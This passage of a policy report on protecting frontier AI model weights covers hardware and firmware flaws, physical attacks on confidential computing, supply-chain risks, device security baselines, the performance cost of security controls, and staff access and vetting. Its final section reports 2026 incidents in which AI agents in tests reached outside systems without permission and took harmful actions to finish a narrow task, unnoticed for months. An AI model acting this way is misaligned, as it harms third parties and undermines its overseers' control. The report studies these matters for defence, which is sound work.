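In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a more serious flaw, in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which connects GPUs to containers. Many operators run programs in containers, which are meant to keep each program apart from the rest of the machine. Eclypsium reports that the flaw let a malicious container take full control of the server and scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity. The toolkit supported AI services at every major cloud provider. An attacker had to be able to run a container on the machine, which any paying customer of a shared service could do. In a cluster with one owner, the attacker would need to be an employee, an intruder or an AI agent with permission to run code. Nvidia issued a fix, and its security work ordinarily covers flaws of this kind.

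BMCs can be attacked over a network too. Guo and Tomlinson list flaws that leak passwords, give full remote access or let an attacker move from the BMC to the server. In June 2025 CISA, the US cyber defence agency, added a flaw in BMC software supplied by AMI to its list of flaws that attackers had used. The flaw let anyone who could reach the controller over the network bypass the login. AMI had already released a fix, but server makers had to adapt it to their products before operators could install it. In the meantime, an isolated management network would have kept most attackers from reaching the controller.

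A compromised BMC can also lead to an attack on UEFI, the software that starts the motherboard. Guo and Tomlinson describe another way to attack firmware that is particularly relevant to rented clusters. Some cloud companies rent out whole servers without running any of their own software on them, so an attacker who rents one has full control and could leave malicious code in the firmware for the next customer. A developer that rents such a server should verify its firmware before loading any weights.

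Patching and network isolation, which general baselines already cover, work against all of these attacks. Confidential computing also protects the weights when an attacker escapes a container or takes over a BMC, because control of the server no longer gives access to them.

### Attacks that need hands on the machine

Evidence from physical attacks is less favourable to confidential computing. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, October 2025) extracted secret keys from the protected environments of recent Intel and AMD server processors. The attack used equipment costing less than $1,000, but required physical access to the server and administrator control over it. With a stolen attestation key, the researchers could make an unprotected machine appear to be a genuine one running Nvidia's GPU confidential computing.

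They only had to break the CPU that attested to the system, not the GPU. This strongly supports the SL5 demand that an accelerator's protection should not depend on the host. A few weeks earlier, *Battering RAM*, by De Meulemeester, Oswald and colleagues, had shown that a device costing about $50 could defeat protections in older Intel and AMD systems.

Intel and AMD place attacks of this kind outside their products' threat models, and Thiergart and colleagues report that commercial threat models for accelerators exclude physical attacks too. This is a problem for cloud customers who buy confidential computing partly to avoid having to trust the data centre's operator, because the operator's technicians can open the servers. Confidential computing therefore protects customers much better against the operator's remote administrators than against its on-site staff, and customers worried about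 on-site staff need to know who can enter the building.

These two attacks are less of a risk to a developer with its own guarded site, because an attacker would have to bring in equipment and attach it to a server unnoticed. If the room is secure and two people attend every repair, the developer might reasonably accept a threat model that excludes physical attacks. That choice would be harder to justify if the same machines were in a rented hall abroad.

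Some attackers may not need to touch the hardware. In a side-channel attack, the attacker infers secrets such as encryption keys by measuring power use, electromagnetic signals or other emissions. IAPS judges that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against these attacks. Independent researchers have difficulty studying the hardware because its designs are proprietary, so the lack of published attacks on a particular accelerator is weak evidence that it is safe.

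### Suppliers, Chinese components and software packages

NIST's main guide to supply chain security is Special Publication 800-161. NIST published the current revision in 2022 and updated it in November 2024. The guide explains how to apply the general catalogue's controls to suppliers and adds some of its own. One of these, SR-13, is an inventory of direct suppliers that records what each provides and how critical it is.

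For at least ten controls, Thiergart and colleagues largely advise applying SP 800-161, and they write new requirements mainly for the accelerator itself. This supports the view that general standards already deal well with suppliers as organisations, but those standards lack a specification for the chip.

The guide works best for a buyer that can turn a supplier down. A developer that needs 50,000 of the newest accelerators may have to accept whatever answers a supplier gives. Its direct suppliers also depend on many other companies for boards, cables, power supplies and cooling equipment.

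IAPS considers components made in China especially risky, though it accepts that attackers could tamper with products made elsewhere. It also sees dependence on Chinese components as a danger because China could cut off supply. IAPS wants governments to identify which components come from China and then move production to more trusted places. For the United States, it suggests using technology import rules and export licence conditions.

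Country of origin is a crude test, because an attacker can intercept a shipment from anywhere. But it may be the only practical one for parts that have no firmware. A root of trust can't detect a microphone in a power supply or a tap in a cable. For such parts, an operator has to rely on inspection, shielding and knowing who made them. Replacing a supplier can take years.

A cluster's software also has a supply chain. Guo and Tomlinson describe a December 2022 attack on PyTorch, a widely used framework for building AI models, in which a malicious package called torchtriton replaced a genuine component. The attack affected people who had installed the daily test versions, not the stable releases. In 2024, a criminal group called NullBulge put malicious code in projects on GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers share software and models.

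Attesting the accelerator would have caught neither, because the malicious code ran as an ordinary program on top of genuine firmware. A developer can instead keep its own store of approved packages and accept only files whose hashes it has checked. The high baseline includes SI-7(15), which requires cryptographic checks on chosen software before installation, and the SL5 draft applies this control to all code that runs on accelerators in a weight enclave. A signature doesn't help if the developer approves a package without noticing malicious code in it.

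### Device baselines from the Open Compute Project

Large buyers have been writing their own hardware requirements. In an article for IOActive (2023), a former security chief of Microsoft's cloud group recalls that every device and its firmware needed a clean security report before Microsoft would buy it for its data centres. The work grew faster than the company could manage. Microsoft adds that buyers usually didn't share their results, so a supplier might repeat much the same audit for several customers.

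In 2023 Microsoft, Google and the Open Compute Project introduced a shared review programme called S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement). *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) describes the process. An approved reviewer starts with a threat model, then examines the device in up to three scopes. Scope 1 covers flaws that would let an attacker compromise a component. Scope 2 adds interactions between components, and Scope 3 adds physical attacks. The reviewer reports to the vendor, which can fix the problems and ask for a retest.

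These reviews have found problems. Kondziela and colleagues, who carry them out for the security company NCC Group, describe a device with unclear boundaries between its main system and a new protected environment, which would have allowed an attack from one to the other. In another review, they quickly showed that a physical attack on secure boot was plausible. NCC Group also reviewed Caliptra and found 26 vulnerabilities, which the developers fixed before publication.

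No device can fail a S.A.F.E. review. The vendor decides whether to publish the short report required to claim endorsement, and that report can contain unresolved problems, so a buyer has to read it and check which scopes it covers. Each endorsement also applies to only one combination of product and firmware. When a vendor releases an urgent fix, an operator may have to choose between reviewed firmware with a known flaw and corrected firmware that no reviewer has seen. Installing the fix will usually be the better choice, but the fleet will then run firmware that the report doesn't cover.

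Caliptra is a ready-made root of trust that a manufacturer can build into a CPU, GPU or other data centre chip to provide identity, measured boot and attestation, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*. Its design is public, so outsiders can look for mistakes, but they can't tell whether a factory made the chip to that design. The CHIPS Alliance says version 2.1 lets the owner as well as the manufacturer endorse the firmware, which could reduce a developer's dependence on one company's signing key. It also supports storage drives that can prove they have erased their data, which would be useful when disposing of them.

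In January 2026 the Open Compute Project added S.O.L.I.D. (Securing Of Latest Infrastructure Devices), a set of minimum requirements for each type of device. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, these include quantum-resistant firmware signatures and protection against rollback to older versions. A root of trust must measure the firmware for attestation, and in accelerators it must also resist physical tampering and side-channel attacks. Buyers are therefore asking for some of the physical protection that commercial threat models exclude. But S.O.L.I.D. requires this protection only for the root of trust, whereas SL5 also requires it for the cores and memory that hold the weights.

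Tetrel's *Open Compute Project* says that vendors themselves declare whether they meet S.O.L.I.D., and that reviewers check these declarations during a S.A.F.E. review. If a device misses a requirement, the reviewer records whether it is still secure. Tetrel and Keysight both sell such reviews, and the Semiconductor Engineering article promotes Keysight's service, so neither company is a neutral judge of how well the arrangement works.

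### Whether device baselines are faster than a site standard

Device baselines have moved faster so far. By the time NIST published its draft analysis of AI data centres in July 2026, S.A.F.E. had been running for about three years and S.O.L.I.D. had reached version 1.0. Large buyers can also enforce requirements without a law. *Caliptra*, an analyst's article from SemiAnalysis, predicted that Microsoft and Google would require Caliptra in the processors, network chips and storage controllers they buy. Few manufacturers would want to lose both customers, and every other buyer of the same chip would benefit.

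The speed comes partly from having a small group in charge. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded Caliptra and form its technical committee, which decides major questions by a three-quarters vote, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025). Any three of them can therefore carry a decision. All four design accelerators and could resist a requirement that would delay their products. S.O.L.I.D. sets out the minimum that cloud providers expect, and a minimum that suits every cloud customer is unlikely to be enough against a state with a billion dollars to spend.

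A secure device can also end up in an insecure cluster. S.O.L.I.D. can require an accelerator to support attestation, but the operator has to check the results and decide what to do when a device fails the check. The operator also chooses who may update firmware, whether the management network is isolated, and how technicians handle a broken server. A site standard would have to cover these decisions. IAPS recommends writing one in phases, beginning with current best practice and later adding protection against state attackers.

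A site standard can cite the device baselines instead of repeating them. It might require S.O.L.I.D. compliance for every accelerator, a published Scope 3 review for those that hold frontier weights, and a limit on how long unreviewed firmware may run. NIST could add such rules to an overlay fairly quickly. However, chips already installed cannot gain device-controlled memory isolation, so manufacturers need to receive the most demanding hardware requirements while they are still designing the next generation.

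## What security controls cost in training performance

Accelerators that encrypt everything they send can protect weights from a compromised server, but they may also slow training. Much of the case for tailoring a baseline to AI clusters rests on similar concerns about performance. The supercomputer overlay relaxes many controls to preserve performance, but it includes no measurements of how much they reduce it. Published measurements now exist for some controls, mainly confidential computing, and show losses from almost nothing to more than a third of a server's throughput.

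### How small costs grow in a large cluster

The most obvious obstacle to inspecting a cluster's traffic is its volume. If 10,000 accelerators each have a 400 Gbit/s link to the fabric, they can together send 4,000 Tbit/s. If one firewall could inspect 1 Tbit/s, the operator would need 4,000 of them to check everything before it arrived. Links inside a rack are faster still. VentureBeat puts the total NVLink bandwidth of a 72-GPU Vera Rubin rack at 260 terabytes a second, or about 2,080 Tbit/s, which is more than half the capacity of the entire 10,000-accelerator fabric.

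Inspecting gradient traffic would also detect little, because firewalls check for known attacks or forbidden content. Gradients are long lists of numbers that change at every step, and stolen weights would look much like them.

Delay is a subtler problem, because in synchronised training every machine waits for the slowest. If each of *N* machines has an independent chance *p* of being late in a given step, the share of steps that run late is

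1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose a step normally takes ten seconds, and a security program pauses each of 10,000 machines for one second in 0.01% of steps. Each machine loses only 0.001% of its own time, but about 63% of steps run late, so the run takes about 6% longer. The slowdown is this large because the machines pause at different times. If they all paused in the same step, only 0.01% of steps would run late, so an operator could avoid nearly all of the slowdown by scheduling the pauses together.

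At an assumed price of $2 per accelerator per hour, running 100,000 accelerators for 30 days costs $144 million, so a 1% slowdown from security controls costs about $1.4 million. A later release might cost the developer more than that.

### Confidential computing when a server runs a finished model

Most of the measurements come from companies with a stake in confidential computing. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared performance with confidential computing on and off, using one server with eight B200 GPUs. Both work at Confidential.ai, and they name no outside funder. With well-configured software, a model with 229 billion weights lost about 3% of its throughput on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four. The loss on eight GPUs rose to about 14% when the answers were short.

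On a single GPU, the throughput lost to confidential computing depended almost entirely on the serving software. A model with 8 billion weights lost 34% to 39% with the software as shipped, while a larger model on patched software typically lost about 1%. After each token, the server's CPU normally reads the result back from the GPU while the GPU computes the next token. Under confidential computing, the result is copied through an encrypted staging area and the CPU waits for the copy, which leaves the GPU idle. The patches move the waiting to a separate thread.

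Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* gives a headline figure of 98% of normal performance, but only two of the 14 results in the company's own tests reached that level. The tests ran a model with 397 billion weights on B300 GPUs. Throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, leaving an average of about 96% of normal performance. The loss is still small, but Nvidia used software it had helped to adapt.

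Unadapted software does much worse. Verma and Drean (2026) found in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* that the wait for each token more than doubled at low load with one popular program. They work at Tinfoil, which runs customers' models in protected hardware. Yin and Wang (2026) measured losses of 13% to 27% on B300 GPUs in *The Serialized Bridge*, although arithmetic ran at 99.8% of normal speed. They work at Phala, another company in the field, and most of their figures come from single runs.

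Yin and Wang also found that the penalty grows as chips get faster, since a fixed delay takes up a larger share of a shorter task. Similar serving software lost about 10% on a slower GPU of the same generation and about 26% on the B300, though the software versions differed.

Data transfers between the CPU and GPU slow down the most. On the B300, a single program's transfers fell to about a fifth of their normal speed. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, saw the effect on an H100 that repeatedly swapped models in and out of memory. Throughput was 45% to 70% higher without protection, so turning protection on reduced it by 31% to 41%.

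A training run rarely swaps models, but it does copy checkpoints. At the speeds Yin and Wang measured, an accelerator holding 100 GB of training state would need about eight seconds to copy it to the CPU, instead of under two. If training stopped for this every ten minutes, the run would lose about 1% of its time. Restarts after a failure would also take longer, but better software can shorten them. Yin and Wang cut the time to load one large model from 287 seconds to 8.4 by spreading the transfer over several protected connections.

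### Confidential computing during training

The table gives results for training on real protected hardware. Verma and Drean measured fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources because it trains only a small set of added weights.

| Study | Server | Workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 GPUs | 41 billion weights, 16-bit arithmetic | 12% |
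| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 GPUs | 41 billion weights, 8-bit arithmetic | 19% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 GPUs | 43 billion weights, mixture of experts | 10% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300 GPUs | Llama 3.3 70B, full fine-tuning | 21% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300 GPUs | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 30% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200 GPUs | Gemma 4 31B, full fine-tuning | 18% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200 GPUs | Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 32% |

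A 12% loss of throughput makes each step about 13% longer. For the 100,000 accelerators in the earlier illustration, that would add about $19 million to the cost of a 30-day run, if the eight-GPU result held at that scale.

Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole loss to encrypted traffic between GPUs. This is probably too simple, because the H200 doesn't encrypt its NVLink traffic and still lost 18% in full fine-tuning. Verma and Drean measured an extra delay of 9 to 13 microseconds for each small exchange between H200s, and 10 to 15 microseconds between B300s. They attribute this delay to a fixed setup cost in Nvidia's firmware, which faster encryption wouldn't remove. With Blackwell GPUs, the network switch also can't add up gradients, because it can no longer read them.

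The 8-bit result is harder to explain. Asad and Grunseid suggest that 8-bit arithmetic shortens each step, so encryption takes up a larger share of it. But without protection, their 8-bit step was slower than their 16-bit step, at 14.5 seconds compared with 13.95.

The later hardware results are a much better guide to the slowdown than older figures, which are far higher. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* that a training step on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for the language model GPT-2-XL. Nvidia had not released drivers for this arrangement, so the University of Southern California team imitated the encryption with its own programs on the GPUs. The team checked the imitation against only one real protected GPU, so the check didn't cover encryption between GPUs.

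Lee and colleagues do explain clearly why small messages are expensive. In a common method of pooling gradients, *n* GPUs pass pieces around a ring. One round of pooling takes 2(*n* − 1) passes, and in each pass every GPU encrypts the piece it sends and decrypts the piece it receives. If the GPUs pool gradients *k* times in each training step, the number of encryptions and decryptions on each GPU is

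4*k*(*n* − 1)

Training GPT-2-XL on a group of four GPUs involved pooling gradients 142 times a step, which required 1,704 operations per GPU. Bundling the gradients into fewer, larger messages reduced the slowdown from 41.6 times to about three times. Operators can make this kind of change without new hardware.

### Encrypting traffic between servers

All of these tests used a single server, while a frontier training run uses thousands. Servers in a training cluster exchange data by remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which the network cards bypass the CPU. Links now carry hundreds of gigabits a second, and sending data through software on the CPU can become a bottleneck, according to *The Life of a Token* (2026), a survey of communication in AI systems.

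Asad and Grunseid report that turning on confidential computing on Blackwell blocks direct transfers between a network card and GPU memory. The data has to pass through the CPU at each end, over an encrypted staging path that ran at about 10 GB/s (80 Gbit/s) in their tests, a fifth of the speed of a 400 Gbit/s link. Yin and Wang reached 34 to 40 GB/s by running several processes at once, so the real loss might be smaller. Neither team measured training across servers.

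A planned standard called TDISP would let the GPU and network card exchange encrypted data directly, but Asad and Grunseid say their system did not yet have the necessary hardware and driver support. For the Rubin generation, Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims performance "comparable to unencrypted models" without giving a measurement. Nvidia's claim that its DOCA software can encrypt at 800 Gbit/s also describes encryption speed and doesn't show how much longer a training step would take.

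An operator could instead encrypt only the traffic between servers and leave the GPUs unprotected. *RoCE BALBOA* (Heer, Ramhorst et al., 2025) describes an open network card design from ETH Zurich that encrypts RDMA traffic at the full speed of a 100 Gbit/s link. The card's basic performance is comparable to that of commercial cards. However, it uses a simple encryption mode (AES-ECB) that turns identical blocks of data into identical blocks of ciphertext and doesn't detect tampering. A cluster would need a stronger mode and a speed of at least 400 Gbit/s.

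*Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) puts encryption in a programmable switch instead, which spares the server's CPU the work. The cable between the server and the switch then carries unencrypted data. This could work better for links that leave a building than for links within a rack, where someone who can tap one cable can probably reach the others.

### Encrypting storage and running monitoring software

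Encrypting checkpoints on disk should slow training far less, since it happens outside the training step. Asad and Grunseid found that one core of their server's processor could encrypt up to 13.9 GB a second. If 1,250 servers shared the writing of a 14 TB checkpoint, each would encrypt 11.2 GB, which a single core could do in under a second at that rate. This calculation ignores the time to fetch keys.

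Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues (2024), in *High-Performance Computing Security Architecture, Threat Analysis, and Security Posture*, warn that key management needs careful performance analysis. They also point out that encrypting a whole file system doesn't separate one user from another, but giving users or groups their own keys does. Those keys can prevent even an administrator from reading the files. For model weights, that protection would probably be worth more than a faster cipher.

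There is much less evidence on how monitoring programs on each server affect training performance. Guo and colleagues advise operators to benchmark each security tool before deciding whether its overhead is acceptable, but they give no figures. Average CPU use would be a poor guide to the slowdown. A program that steadily takes 1% of a server's CPU might not slow training at all, because the accelerators do most of the arithmetic and the CPU may have capacity to spare, but one that is idle for an hour and then occupies the CPU for a second could hold up the whole cluster.

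Confidential computing also makes monitoring harder. According to Asad and Grunseid, it disables detailed tracing of GPU programs, because a trace could leak protected data. A developer that turns on confidential computing keeps administrators from reading the weights but loses one possible way to notice an unusual program.

### Cheaper substitutes and what they miss

The usual alternative to inspecting traffic on the fabric is to inspect the much smaller flow of data that enters or leaves the cluster, and to put training traffic, management and user logins on physically separate networks. Guo and colleagues strongly recommend separate networks, which also make each kind of traffic easier to monitor. These measures don't stop an intruder who is already inside from moving between servers. RDMA increases this risk because it bypasses the operating system's access controls, and Heer and colleagues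 cite research showing how easily an attacker can take over an existing RDMA connection.

Network cards and switches can monitor some of that internal traffic. A card with its own processor can record which machines exchange data and how much, and an intruder who controls the server can't easily turn it off. Training traffic is fairly regular, so a server that suddenly contacts a new machine should stand out. Heer and colleagues put a small machine-learning model on their card to examine the contents of packets at 100 Gbit/s. The Foundation for American Innovation says accelerator fabrics have no inspection points, and this prototype suggests that the reason is a lack of products more than a physical limit. Covering the 4,000 Tbit/s in the earlier illustration would still take 40,000 such cards.

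A monitor on the network card can't inspect traffic that stays inside a rack, where each Rubin GPU has 3.6 terabytes a second of NVLink bandwidth, 72 times the capacity of a 400 Gbit/s network link. The card also can't read traffic that the GPU has already encrypted. A switch that only counts bytes can't distinguish weights from gradients.

Checking servers between jobs avoids any delay during training. Guo and colleagues suggest that operators reboot each server, reset its GPUs, validate its firmware and confirm that nobody has changed critical files. If this took ten minutes once every 30 days, it would use about 0.02% of the server's time. But a training run can last months, and a thief could enter, copy the weights and leave before the next check. A reboot would also erase any malicious program that existed only in memory, along with evidence of it. Operators could check more often with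 little extra downtime by doing so whenever a failure has already stopped the run.

Guo and colleagues suggest something similar for malware scans, which can slow running jobs. At 1 GB a second, scanning a petabyte would take more than 11 days. They propose scanning files as users write them, then in batches when users read them. Neither scan would detect an authorised user copying an uninfected checkpoint.

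Staged patching, in which operators update a few servers at a time, uses as much machine time as patching every server at once. If a patch takes an hour, stopping all 100,000 accelerators to install it costs $200,000, or 0.14% of the 30-day bill. Patching 1% of the servers at a time takes about four days and leaves the last servers vulnerable until the end. However, training can continue if there are spare servers, and a faulty patch affects only a few machines. For an urgent flaw, the operator would often do better to save a checkpoint, stop the run and patch every server at once.

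### Which controls truly conflict with performance

The controls that conflict with performance act within a training step, on many machines at once. Inspecting all fabric traffic is the clearest case. An overlay can reasonably replace it with guarding the fabric's edge and monitoring from the network cards. Confidential computing across Blackwell servers is probably another case, until network cards can access protected GPU memory directly. Scans that start at random times on each server also conflict with training, but operators can fix this by rescheduling them.

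Within one server, confidential computing causes a large but workable loss of training performance, 10% to 21% for everything except LoRA. That loss is easier to justify on rented machines than at a developer's own site. There, requiring two administrators for every sensitive action would give some of the same protection and take up staff time but no accelerator time.

Most of the other controls are inconvenient but barely slow training. Multi-factor authentication, least privilege and records of who opened which checkpoint take effect when someone logs in, opens a file or changes a setting, while training continues on the accelerators. Encrypting checkpoints and patching for an hour a month take up little training time compared with the hardware failures that operators already plan for. An operator who wants an exemption from one of these controls on performance grounds should have to measure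 the slowdown, and measure it again when the software changes, since patches alone removed nearly all of the performance loss on a single GPU.

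## Restricting people and AI agents without stopping research

Requiring two people to approve a sensitive action uses almost no accelerator time, but it can keep a researcher waiting. The delay a developer has to accept depends on how many people and programs really need the weights.

### Who and what needs the weights

Most employees who work with a model need only its answers, which they can get through a gateway without being able to open the weights file. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues lists four kinds of work that need direct access: training, fine-tuning, inference, and interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings). Operators who maintain the machines and AI agents that write and run code for researchers also come close to the weights. The table suggests how least privilege (AC-6) could apply to each of these groups.

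| User | Why it comes near the weights | Minimum access |
|---|---|---|
| Training job | Reads and updates the weights throughout a run | Read and write the checkpoints of that run only |
| Inference server | Reads the weights to generate answers | Read one approved version, with no right to change or copy it |
| Fine-tuning job | Starts from a finished model and saves an altered one | Read the original and write to a separate location |
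| Interpretability researcher | Records or alters the model's internal activity | Submit approved analysis programs and receive the results |
| Operator | Repairs servers and restarts jobs | Control the machines without holding the decryption key |
| AI agent | Writes code and runs experiments | Query the model, and submit code through the same checks as a person |

Interpretability is the hardest case because researchers record so many of the numbers that pass between a model's layers. If a model has 100 layers and each produces 16,000 two-byte numbers for every token, a complete record takes up 3.2 megabytes per token. With an egress limit of 1 Mbit/s, exporting one token's record would take 26 seconds. Researchers would have to run their analysis beside the weights and export only the results, so they need to run their own programs inside the enclave.

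Training jobs and inference servers use their own accounts day and night, and an intruder who takes over one of these accounts can read the weights without tricking any researcher. A developer that counts only the staff with permission to open the weights would miss these accounts, as well as the people who administer the machines, some of whom may work for a cloud company.

### From central storage to signed code

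The least strict control is to keep weights in central storage and forbid copies anywhere else. RAND includes this rule in SL2. It should not hinder researchers much, since a laptop is too small to run a frontier model. Thiergart said in May 2025 that researchers' laptops sometimes still held weights.

Hardware-bound login ties an account to a physical device, such as a security key or a chip in a company laptop. The device holds a private key that never leaves it, and signs a message that includes the address of the site requesting the login. A fake login page therefore gets a signature that the real site will reject. Hardware-bound login doesn't help if an attacker already controls the laptop and can wait for its user to log in.

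Time limits on access reduce what a thief can do with a stolen account. An employee requests access for a task and loses it automatically afterwards. Someone who needs the weights for two hours a week would then have access for about 1% of the week. A thief could still request access in the employee's name, so a second person should review each request.

Two-person approval (AC-3(2)) guards against dishonest employees as well as stolen accounts. Under the SL5 draft, at least one of the two people approving an operation on the weights must have the highest staff clearance. The developer can enforce two-person approval with software, or by splitting the decryption key so that neither person's part works alone. Splitting the key is stronger, because an administrator might tamper with the software. NIST suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion harder.

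A training run that reloads a checkpoint after every hardware failure can't wait for two people to approve each reload, especially overnight, and people who approve fifty routine requests a day will probably stop reading them. It makes more sense for two people to approve the job's code once and let the job reload its own checkpoints. The developer can then require further approvals only for copying weights out or changing who has access.

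That arrangement works only if the cluster runs exactly the code they approved. NIST's moderate and high baselines already include CM-7(5), which requires systems to block every program that isn't on an approved list. The SL5 draft also requires code in weight enclaves to be tested and signed.

Many researchers work in notebooks, where they type a few lines of code, look at the result and decide what to type next. If an ordinary list of approved programs includes the notebook program, users can run almost anything through it. Thiergart and colleagues close this gap by banning interactive coding environments from weight enclaves.

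Researchers would probably notice this ban more than any other control. If testing and signing took three hours, a researcher who now tries 20 variations in a day, each based on the last, would manage two or three. Confined experiments elsewhere on the isolated network reduce the effect, because their code doesn't need a full human review. A researcher could develop a method there on a smaller model and submit only the finished version for signing. This suits planned experiments but would help less with behaviour that appears only in the largest model.

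### Five vetting tiers and two people in the room

The SL5 draft assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access at level 1 to custody of the weights at level 5. It requires all staff, even at level 1, to fill in its disclosure form.

| Level | What employees agree to | Extra checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Confidentiality and monitoring | Periodic criminal record checks and account audits |
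| 3 | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs | Closer monitoring |
| 4 | Giving notice of travel, two-person approval | Interviews with the employee and with references |
| 5 | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving the company | Interviews, and intensive monitoring of work on the most restricted systems |

The developer would rescreen level 1 staff every 18 months and level 5 staff every 13 months. It could suspend someone's access if warning signs appeared between screenings.

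Only level 5 staff may enter a red zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be there at all times. These rules affect far more people than the custodians, because the whole SL5 network sits in red zones. A level 4 researcher at a desk in a San Francisco office would need a level 5 colleague nearby all day. If one escort could watch ten people, an office with 300 such researchers would need 30 escorts on every shift. The developer could instead raise most researchers to level 5, but that would impose its heaviest restrictions on people who never handle the weights.

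### What developers say they have in place

In 2025 Anthropic said that the security standard that introduced its egress limits also required two people to authorise access to its weights. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a further company-wide effort that began in April 2026. Anthropic reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. It also set its clusters to block outgoing traffic by default and required internal services to verify each other's identity. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams paused most new features.

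OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was introducing stronger protection and encryption for the weights of its more capable models and restricting the networks and tools the models could use.

These descriptions are too general for an outsider to judge. Cutting the accounts with standing access from 1,000 to 900 would fit Anthropic's wording as well as cutting them to ten. Neither company's announcements came with an independent audit of who can open its weights. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that OpenAI had published a review by the AI-evaluation non-profit METR of its July security incident, and that Anthropic was still planning a review. A review of one incident is much narrower than an audit of access to the weights.

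Anthropic's own disclosures are a good reason for such an audit. The blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists among them an instance in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters Anthropic introduced in May 2025 did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026. Those filters are meant to prevent misuse, not theft, but an access control could easily have a similar gap, covering employees but not contractors.

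### Whether private companies can vet their staff fairly

Many researchers object to strict access rules because they need to share results and try ideas quickly, and a developer that slows them down may lose them to a competitor. The best reply is that the strictest rules need to apply only to work in environments that hold the weights. That is convincing for people who need only a model's answers, but much less so for interpretability researchers or the hundreds of people who would have to work in red zones.

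Private vetting may also be ineffective, since a foreign intelligence service would choose a recruit whose public record looks clean. Thiergart and colleagues say these limits make two-person approval particularly important. A spy who passes the checks would still need a second person's approval to copy the weights.

Restricting access by nationality has already cut off users it didn't target. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes a letter of 12 June 2026 in which the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that any foreign person, even an employee in the United States, would need a licence to use two of its models. Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* puts the length of the shutdown at nineteen days.

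A permanent rule of this kind would greatly harm American developers. Just Security cites an estimate that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Many of the researchers it excluded could take their knowledge to a competitor in another country.

Just Security proposes vetting people according to the harm they could do. Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and government watch lists. Those who query unreleased models or run tests on dangerous capabilities would face a review of their foreign ties. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the closest scrutiny. The proposal follows a US arms export rule under which nationality alone does not bar someone from controlled information. For certain transfers, the company can instead check for "substantive contacts" with particular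 countries, such as regular travel, business ties or continuing contact with their agents.

This is fairer than a ban by nationality, though it would still weigh more heavily on some groups. A researcher who visits her parents in China every year has more travel to report than a colleague with no family abroad. Some restrictions would remain whatever the vetting found. According to Just Security, US policy is to deny licences for Chinese nationals to receive controlled military technical data, so a developer might have to exclude Chinese nationals from some weapons-related tests.

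State law makes deeper checks harder. In California, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission, and let the candidate request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate shouldn't see a counterintelligence assessment. Thiergart and colleagues also list the feasibility of monitoring staff in California and Illinois as an open question.

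The federal government could help with both problems. A June 2026 presidential memorandum included personnel vetting among the kinds of help agencies may offer AI companies. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the developer only a recommendation, and that Congress could override a few state procedures for the most sensitive jobs. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* includes personnel security among the main parts of a proposed national programme.

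California lets candidates see a report about them, which gives them a chance to correct mistakes. A researcher rejected because of a secret recommendation would lose that chance, though an independent reviewer who could see the government's evidence might restore some of it. Fewer people would need this vetting if fewer could reach the weights, which is another reason to narrow access before expanding vetting.

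### AI agents that reached outside systems

Guo and Tomlinson write in NIST's draft on AI data centres that AI agents are "insiders" too because they are autonomous. Like an employee, an agent may have a legitimate account and permission to run code. But a developer can run thousands of copies of the same agent at once, and a flaw in the model affects them all. An outsider may also be able to steer an agent by placing instructions in text it reads.

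In 2026 agents from several developers accessed outside systems without permission. OpenAI disclosed in July that agents in a cybersecurity test had compromised systems at Hugging Face. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems after someone mistakenly left internet access open in an outside company's test environment. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident with an Anthropic model, in a test that deliberately included internet access. Meta disclosed a similar case that also involved a mistake by an outside tester, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026).

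Anthropic had switched off its models' cybersecurity safeguards for these tests, so the behaviour may not be typical of models in ordinary use. It says its internal security didn't contribute to the July incidents, but admits that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It also found that the models may have kept treating the environment as a simulation despite evidence that it was real, and that they took harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

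As in the case of the Google engineer, useful records existed long before anyone acted on them. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents happened in April and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman. Anthropic says it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts, after the fact.

### The security changes that followed

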